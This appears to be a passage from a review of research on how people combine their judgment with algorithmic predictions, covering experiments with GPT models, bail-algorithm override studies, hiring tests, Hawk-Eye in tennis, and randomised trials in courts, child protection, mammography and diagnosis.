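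In a simple log-odds model, participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the machine's prediction a weight of 0.8, when both should be about 1. Suppose true and false are equally likely beforehand, a person's evidence points to "false" with 70% confidence, and the machine gives a 75% probability of "true". If the person's evidence and the machine's prediction are independent, the statement is 56% likely to be true. A person using the estimated weights would put it at 38% and answer "false".

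Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the distrust of the machine would have raised it by only 0.1. Ideal use of both sources would have raised it by 2.2. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. If the estimates are right, showing people their own error rates should help more than persuading them to trust the machine.

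The radiologists, by contrast, gave the machine's evidence far too little weight but did not give their own judgment too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. This remains a guess, because there was only one experiment on each group, and the tasks and machines differed.

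A designer could try to compensate by exaggerating the machine's confidence, for example by displaying 100% whenever the real probability is above 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would seem to raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7%, but that accuracy would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the displayed figures meant, because the exaggeration hides information.

### How much effort people saved

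People worked less when they saw predictions. In the second stage, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement with advice and 48 without it, and the share who said they had used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. The reduction was largest for high-confidence predictions. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on statements predicted to be true with certainty than on those given a probability of one half.

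This had little effect on the quality of people's own evidence. The chance that their evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points where the machine's probability was below 25%, but by 0.1 points across all statements. The loss of effort was too small to outweigh the benefit of the advice. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a field experiment on recruiters by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which more precise predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%. A curve from that setting might not be convex, in which case a vaguer prediction might be better.

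Selective automation saved far more time than people saved by their own choice. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones, when they received advice on the remaining cases, and 16 seconds when they did not. Accuracy was practically the same, so an employer paying for that time might prefer to leave out the advice.

### What changes with a stronger machine

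In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues project what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced that June in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). They collected the model's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and reused the curve V(x) from the first stage, without recruiting new participants.

| Machine | Machine alone | Advice on every case | Best division | Share of cases going to people |
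|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, Sol would be right 86.4% of the time alone and 86.7% under the best division of cases between Sol and people. People would still decide 13.9% of the cases, but they would add very little, because most of those cases lie near the edges of the range where people do better. Giving people the final say in every case would lower accuracy by more than three points compared with Sol alone.

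The projection assumes that people would do as well on the cases where Sol's predictions are uncertain as they did in 2024 on the cases where GPT-4o's were. But the two sets of cases may be quite different. Some of GPT-4o's uncertain predictions were about facts that a participant could look up in a minute, whereas Sol's predictions already draw on web search. If the remaining statements are harder for people too, the small projected gain could disappear.

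Errors in the database matter more as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels. If that share is typical, Sol is actually wrong on about 5% of all statements, not nearly 14%. The sample is small, but it suggests the projection understates Sol's accuracy. Some of Sol's apparent uncertainty may also come from bad labels, because the researchers used the same labels to calibrate its probabilities. If so, some of the statements passed to people would have no clear answer.

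Sol is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Researchers could update the projection by collecting a newer model's predictions on the same statements, but they would need a new experiment to find out how well people judge the cases that model leaves to them.

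## Records of real decisions: do people override the machine in the right cases?

The participants in these experiments had only the evidence that researchers gave them or that they could find online. At work, people sometimes know something decisive that nobody entered into the machine. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should override it.

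Meehl still opposed overriding formulas freely. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that people see too many such exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. A broken leg is unusual evidence because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. Most reasons people have for departing from a formula are much weaker.

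Suppose a formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and five of them have broken a leg. An observer who overrides the formula for those five corrects five errors. If the observer also overrides it for 50 others on worthless hunches, and the formula is right about 90% of them, these overrides correct another five errors but introduce 45. Only ten of the 55 overrides are right, and accuracy across the 1,000 people is 3.5 percentage points lower than with the formula alone.

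Records of real decisions can show whether people at work override the machine mostly because they know a decisive fact it lacks (a "broken leg") or mostly on a hunch. Judges, managers and doctors have made many thousands of these decisions, with real consequences, and could see the person as well as the file. But the records often don't show whether the decision-maker or the machine was right.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

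When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, the judge may have prevented a crime or jailed someone harmless. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime or skipped court if released. Employers likewise never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and doctors may not learn what a test they didn't order would have found.

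Comparing judges with an algorithm only on released defendants biases the result. If judges detain people for good reasons that the algorithm's data lack, the defendants they release are safer than others with the same score, and the algorithm looks better than it is. Assuming the best or the worst about how detained defendants would have behaved doesn't solve the problem. When Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried both assumptions on a set of bail records in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

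Short of a randomised trial, the best remedy is to use cases where chance determines who decides. Many courts assign each defendant to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved after release, so they can let an algorithm pick the ten riskiest to detain and compare the known outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judges released. If 12 of the algorithm's 80 and 15 of the strict judges' 80 miss court or commit a crime, the algorithm chose better.

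*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of comparison on bail decisions in New York City. It counted mostly failures to appear in court as "crime". In one of its simulations, an algorithm that chose whom to detain reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

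That result supports using prediction algorithms in bail decisions, but it doesn't concern overrides, because the judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions. It also didn't rule out that judges knew more than the records show, or cared about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicted. Ashesh Rambachan later developed a method that allows for both possibilities and applied it to New York judges. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so the other 80% don't necessarily predict well.

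### Judges who see a recommendation and override it

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did see an algorithm's output, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report with each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

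Some of those overrides may occur because a judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, not because they disagree about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants the same way as the algorithm but preferred a different cutoff would get the same result as the algorithm.

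The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges, some of whom released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, against the judge's release rate. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. They repeated the procedure for defendants below a given risk score to estimate what would happen if the court released exactly those people.

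| Release policy | Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83% | 15.9% |
| Algorithm's recommendations | just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Release everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

At the judges' own release rates, overriding raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90%.

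The table shows why random choice could do better. If releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate, the defendants the judges detained must be less risky than those they released. The figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Releasing them would still increase total misconduct, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it.

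The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and a small change in it greatly changes the estimate for the detained minority, which could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm held up when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best and worst for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was 91% when offences were weighted by their cost to society, so a focus on serious crimes does not explain the judges' worse results. A more sophisticated algorithm, similar to the one Kleinberg and colleagues developed, would have done better than 95% of the judges.

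However, these judges had little opportunity to notice a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. They usually decided before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing typically took less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Judges who question defendants at length may learn more facts that the algorithm doesn't have.

### What sets the better judges apart

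The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues split all the judges into two groups by their probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The stronger group includes every judge for whom that probability was below 90%, so it probably contains some who don't beat the algorithm. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above. The difference was not just luck, since judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after an adjustment for noise.

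The stronger judges did not override the machine less often than the others, and they did not differ measurably in experience, gender, race, politics or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that one could easily reach statistical significance by chance.

The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs, then estimated how well the judges would have done by following the predicted decisions. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had useful evidence the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by following their own habits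 consistently. Only 0.7 points of their 3.5-point shortfall came from how they usually used the algorithm's inputs, and most of the rest came from departures that no recorded information predicted.

Some of the inconsistency came from judges reacting to other defendants' cases. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for this fall, because the stronger ones barely reacted. The weaker judges also detained more people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well.

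In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail money, and less weight on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. Supervision and treatment may prevent misconduct, so part of these judges' advantage may come from what they do for the people they release rather than from better prediction. A hospital or court that compared people and machines only on whom they select would overlook that contribution.

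Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't reliably improve the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election. This fits the earlier theory of decision makers who fear being wrong alone.

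### Hiring managers and emergency physicians

Employers also have missing outcomes, since they never see the work of the people they turn down. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li worked around this problem in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave each applicant one of three colours to show how promising they were, and managers could overrule it. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced.

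The researchers then compared managers who had similar applicants but differed in how often they hired someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they had noticed something valuable, their workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers. The researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

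This comparison uses only the average result of each manager's hires, so it can be made without outcomes for rejected applicants, but it can't show which exceptions were mistakes. Some may have been well founded, even among managers whose exceptions did harm overall. Managers who often ignored the test may also have run their workplaces worse in other ways. The pattern does not hold for the judges, as those who overrode most often were no worse than the rest.

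In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer asked whether emergency physicians test the right patients for heart attack. As in the New York bail study, the physicians had not seen the algorithm's predictions. A physician who tests a patient with a low predicted risk, or sends home one with a high predicted risk, may be acting on something noticed in the examination, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the patients. Tests on patients with low predicted risk rarely led to useful treatment, while many untested patients with high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems or die.

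A physician who was only too cautious or only too sparing would either test too much or test too little. Doing both suggests mistakes about which patients are at risk. The researchers confirmed the result by comparing shifts that tested many patients with shifts that tested few, much like comparing strict and lenient judges. Their evidence suggests that physicians consider too few risk factors and give too much weight to striking or stereotypical symptoms.

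Angelova and colleagues also summarise two medical studies of written guidelines rather than machine predictions. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. People do not usually choose worse treatment for themselves on purpose, so some departures may reflect expert knowledge of when a guideline doesn't fit.

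### Testing for knowledge the machine lacks

A person can be less accurate than a machine and still have information that the machine lacks. Researchers can test for this by looking at cases that the machine doesn't distinguish. If a doctor's decisions predict the outcomes of patients who all have the same score, the doctor must be using evidence that the score leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Alur, Laine and colleagues developed it further in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024).

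The researchers used records of 3,617 such patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Physicians decided whom to admit. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula that turns nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

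| Who gets a hospital bed | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were much less accurate than the best cutoff, but their main aim was to avoid sending home anyone in danger. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. For every 100 patients, a cutoff of 7 would lead to about 11 more wrong discharges than the physicians made and about 35 fewer unnecessary admissions. The physicians' policy is therefore better if a wrong discharge is more than about three times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, which seems likely for severe bleeding.

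The researchers first compared patients who matched on all nine facts. On average, the physicians could tell these patients apart, which no formula using only those facts can do. But the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members, so the researchers could not identify which patients benefited from a physician's opinion. They then grouped patients by score alone. The physicians' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cutoff.

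Grouping patients by score shows only that physicians add information to this score. A better formula might get the same information from the nine facts. Alur and colleagues therefore formed groups in which no formula from a large class, decision trees with at most three levels of questions, could predict the outcome much better than chance. This left seven groups that were large enough to study. Within them, the physicians' decisions still carried information about the outcome.

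They also proved how much that information is worth. Within such a group, a prediction based on the physician's decision has a squared error that is lower than that of any formula in the class by at least

4 × (covariance of the physician's decision with the outcome)²,

apart from a small allowance for groups that are not perfectly uniform. For example, suppose half of a group have a bad outcome, the formulas can't separate them, and a physician who admits half of the group is right about 70%. The covariance is 0.10, so the physician's opinion reduces the squared error by at least 0.04. A formula that gives everyone 50% has an error of 0.25. Giving 70% to patients whom the physician admits and 30% to the rest reduces it to 0.21.

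The missing-outcomes problem is smaller here than in bail, but it remains. Patients can receive urgent hospital treatment only after they are admitted, so admission may lead to some of the treatment that counts as proof it was right. That would make the physicians look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues reply that specialists, not the emergency physicians, decide on this treatment, and that deaths and returns to hospital reveal many wrong discharges. A second limit is that the score uses only nine facts. Some of what the physicians noticed may be in the patient's electronic record, where a larger model could find it.

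Extra information alone also doesn't justify overriding a machine. The doctor in the first section's example of 1,000 patients would pass this test, because their opinion distinguishes between patients with the same machine prediction. Yet if a missed disease is twice as harmful as a false alarm, that opinion should never change the decision.

A hospital can check whether the information should change decisions by using the measure of unused information described earlier, which compares the best possible decisions with and without a given signal. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, point out that it can measure either what the machine's prediction would add to the doctor's decisions or what the doctor's decisions would add to the prediction. In the same example, when both errors are equally harmful, the algorithm would add 80 correct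 decisions per 1,000 patients to the doctor's 820, and the doctor would add 20 to the algorithm's 880.

Guo and colleagues also used the measure to design an explanation. A common type of explanation shows how much each feature of a case raised or lowered the machine's prediction. Theirs shows how much each feature contributed to the part of the prediction that people had not already used. In an online experiment, people who saw both types reduced their errors more than people who saw only the common type or no explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether the new explanation would help professionals. Calculating the measure also requires records of the true outcomes, so for bail or hiring, researchers would first have to solve the problem of missing outcomes.

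### When the machine overrules the person

In 2006, professional tennis reversed the usual order by letting a machine overrule human officials. Officials call each ball in or out without seeing the machine's assessment. A player who disagrees can challenge the call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then shows the whole stadium on a big screen where the ball landed. If the official was wrong, the system's result replaces the call.

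Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how tennis officials' own calls changed when players could challenge them using Hawk-Eye. Hawk-Eye records where every ball lands, whether or not anyone challenges the call, so no outcomes are missing. Because it was running at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, the researchers could compare 109 men's singles matches in which players could not challenge with 589 in which they could. They treated Hawk-Eye's measurements as the truth, but its average error of 3.6 mm may make the results less reliable for the balls closest to the line.

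The two kinds of mistake have different consequences for an official. If the official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the player who hit it usually loses the point. A mistaken "out" call interrupts the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that ruling too.

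Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in, accepting more mistaken "in" calls to avoid mistaken "out" calls. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it.

Officials also adjusted within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, they shifted their later close calls away from that kind of mistake, and they shifted more when they had wrongly stopped play. Almog and colleagues consider embarrassment at being overruled as one explanation, but they cannot tell from their data whether officials were embarrassed, wanted to avoid disputes, or simply learned where they tend to go wrong.

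The tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and only seven of the 35 in the data came before the change. When the researchers compared only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But Almog and colleagues cite supporting evidence from two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball's new challenge system, in which umpires also adjusted their close calls in response to challenges.

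For balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges than without, although this difference was not statistically significant. The loss of effort that Athey and colleagues predict in theory when a machine can catch people's mistakes did not appear, perhaps because officials are corrected in public, whereas a worker whose mistakes are fixed silently faces no consequences.

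The shift in errors matters when deciding whether to install such a system, because it can offset some of the benefit of corrections. Players do not challenge every mistake, and Hawk-Eye corrected only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls within 100 mm of the line. If the 34% also applied to balls just outside the line, and officials had not changed their behaviour, the rate of mistaken "in" calls there would have fallen from 25% to about 17% after correction. Because officials made more of these mistakes, the rate fell only to about 22%.

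If the two errors are equally harmful, the drop in mistaken "out" calls makes up for the rise in mistaken "in" calls. If correcting a call also has no downside, Almog and colleagues calculate that the system is worth spending about 32% more on than one would forecast from the officials' old calls, because the officials changed how they made calls. But if an uncorrected mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected mistaken "out" call, that change makes the system worth less than forecast.

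## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and cancer screening

Records of managers' decisions are hard to interpret because managers who often override a machine may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance determines the cases in which people see the machine's prediction. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, so any lasting difference between them is probably an effect of the prediction. The trials in courts, child protection and cancer screening also involved real people and consequences, and decision makers could use whatever they knew about a case.

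These trials usually lack a third group of cases that the machine decides alone, because the law or medical ethics requires a person to decide. With only two groups, researchers can test whether people do better with a prediction than without one, but they need further assumptions or calculations to test for complementarity.

### A risk score in bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends one of the two options. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

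Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues reanalysed it with a new method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), using 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The table shows how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
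|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. To find out whether the decisions also improved, the researchers considered two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who went on to commit a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind, but random assignment let the researchers measure how much it changed.

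Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and 190 of these defendants commit a new crime while 560 do not. With the score, the judge grants 740, and 175 commit a new crime while 565 do not. The judge therefore grants 15 fewer signature bonds to people who go on to commit a new crime. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. With the score, five more of these people receive one, so five fewer must face unnecessary bail. The judge makes 20 fewer errors with the score, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

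Comparing the judge with the recommendation alone is harder. In the 943 cases decided without the score, the judge required bail from 89 defendants for whom the recommendation was a signature bond. The data don't show how many of the 89 would have committed a crime on a signature bond, so the recommendation could have been right about anywhere from none to all of them. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere within a range of about 19 percentage points. Outcomes from the cases where the judge saw the score narrow that range.

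Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. They conclude that the algorithm performs worse than the judge. For new crimes, though, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, including equal harm, the data do not show which was better.

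Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm set to the same release rate. The Dane County result seems to contradict this, but the formula there was stricter than the judge. It recommended bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge required bail from 25% when deciding without it. Only about a quarter of defendants committed a new crime, so a stricter rule tends to produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants equally well. A more lenient cutoff might have changed the result.

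The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the same cases, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. It received only the facts behind the risk scores, so the test is weak evidence of how a model with the full case file would perform.

### When the decision hardly affects the outcome

The summary of the full trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the score changed decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But among all defendants, 28% committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly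 between the groups either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changes what defendants do. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, so even a judge who identified all of them could prevent misconduct by no more than that share. At a score of 5, 13 in 100 defendants were moved from signature bonds to bail. If those 13 were typical, moving them would prevent less than one case of misconduct.

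A trial that measures only crime and missed court dates could therefore fail to detect an improvement in the judge's predictions. But better predictions would do little to reduce crime, because predicting who will offend does not identify the people whom bail would deter.

Earlier evidence on the same score was inconsistent. In the supporting information to their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues describe studies that compared courts before and after reforms that included the score. In one study, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. In another, missed court dates eventually rose. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of the other reforms or of changes over time.

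Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial's first analysis covered only one judge, so another judge might respond to the score differently.

### A risk score for child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a risk-scoring tool in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. It uses past child-welfare records, nearly all of which the workers could look up. The workers also know the new allegation, which the tool does not use.

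The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. It randomly assigned households to have their scores either shown to the team or hidden, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state. Access to the tool reduced admissions for injury by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which meets the threshold (p = 0.046).

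The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit that the researchers had chosen in advance became less common. But they had not chosen in advance how to combine them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The clearest result was a fall in the share of children with extremely high harm, from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but they had not planned that analysis either.

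The workers achieved this by investigating more of the children who suffered harm and fewer of those in better health. They investigated no more families in total and no more of the children with high scores, so the result did not come from following the score. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score available, their discussions paid more attention to family structure and to how a family's circumstances had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

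If that is right, a machine can help even when the person could find all the evidence it uses. In the theory of shared evidence, a prediction doesn't help an ideal decision maker who already has all the evidence behind it. These workers had access to the records but little time to read them. People in other experiments worked less when they saw a prediction, but these workers seem to have shifted their effort to evidence the machine lacked.

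The county had good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. It had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. As in the bail trial, a high risk does not mean that intervening is likely to help. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score and no history.

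The tool also appears to have changed decisions about low-risk children. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with such scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. This result is uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

The trial could not include an arm in which the tool decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if it had, and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool alone would have. That would be complementarity, but the estimate depends on assumptions about investigations that never took place, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two randomised groups.

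Workers followed a score more closely in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, found that supervisors who saw a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The children may have been safer, but moving children out of their homes could also reduce reports about those homes. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits for injury fell without a clear fall in later reports, which suggests that the two measures can diverge.

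### AI in breast cancer screening

In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

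In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The table combines results from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

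| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The 12% difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

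The rates in the table imply that screening detected about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. Screening with AI thus found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Since the groups were almost the same size, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light during the follow-up period. Early detection may have helped some of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, so the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show how many women benefited.

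Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports. The workload fell because the software assigned some mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. This halves the number of readings for each of those mammograms, so a 44% reduction means that about 88% of all mammograms had only one reader.

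It is less clear why the radiologists detected more cancers, because the trial changed several things at once. Removing the second reader from most mammograms is unlikely to have increased detection by itself. The software may have helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, or they may have benefited from knowing that a mammogram had a high risk score. They may also have looked more carefully at a group of mammograms because it contained more cancers than usual. The experiment with pictures of galaxies showed that people's accuracy can depend on the mix of cases they receive.

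Researchers could separate these effects by randomising the two uses of the software independently. One group would have two readers with detection support, another would have one or two readers without it, a third would use the software in both ways, and a fourth wouldn't use it at all. A hospital that adopts both uses can expect similar results without this information, but one that wants only detection support needs it. The trial also can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because at least one of them read every mammogram.

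### Faster diagnosis without better accuracy

It is easier to measure a machine's own accuracy on past cases with known answers, although no patient is then at risk. Johannes Knitza and colleagues used such cases in the ALLIANCE trial to test Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with European certification for medical use (RheumNow, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). In the trial, 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three patients from published case reports. Half could use the system, and the rest could use any resource except a language model.

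| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for physicians' accuracy before they had help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which attributes the paper to Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. Both groups improved by about the same amount, so the system did not make physicians more accurate than ordinary reference tools did, but it cut the time they spent by more than half.

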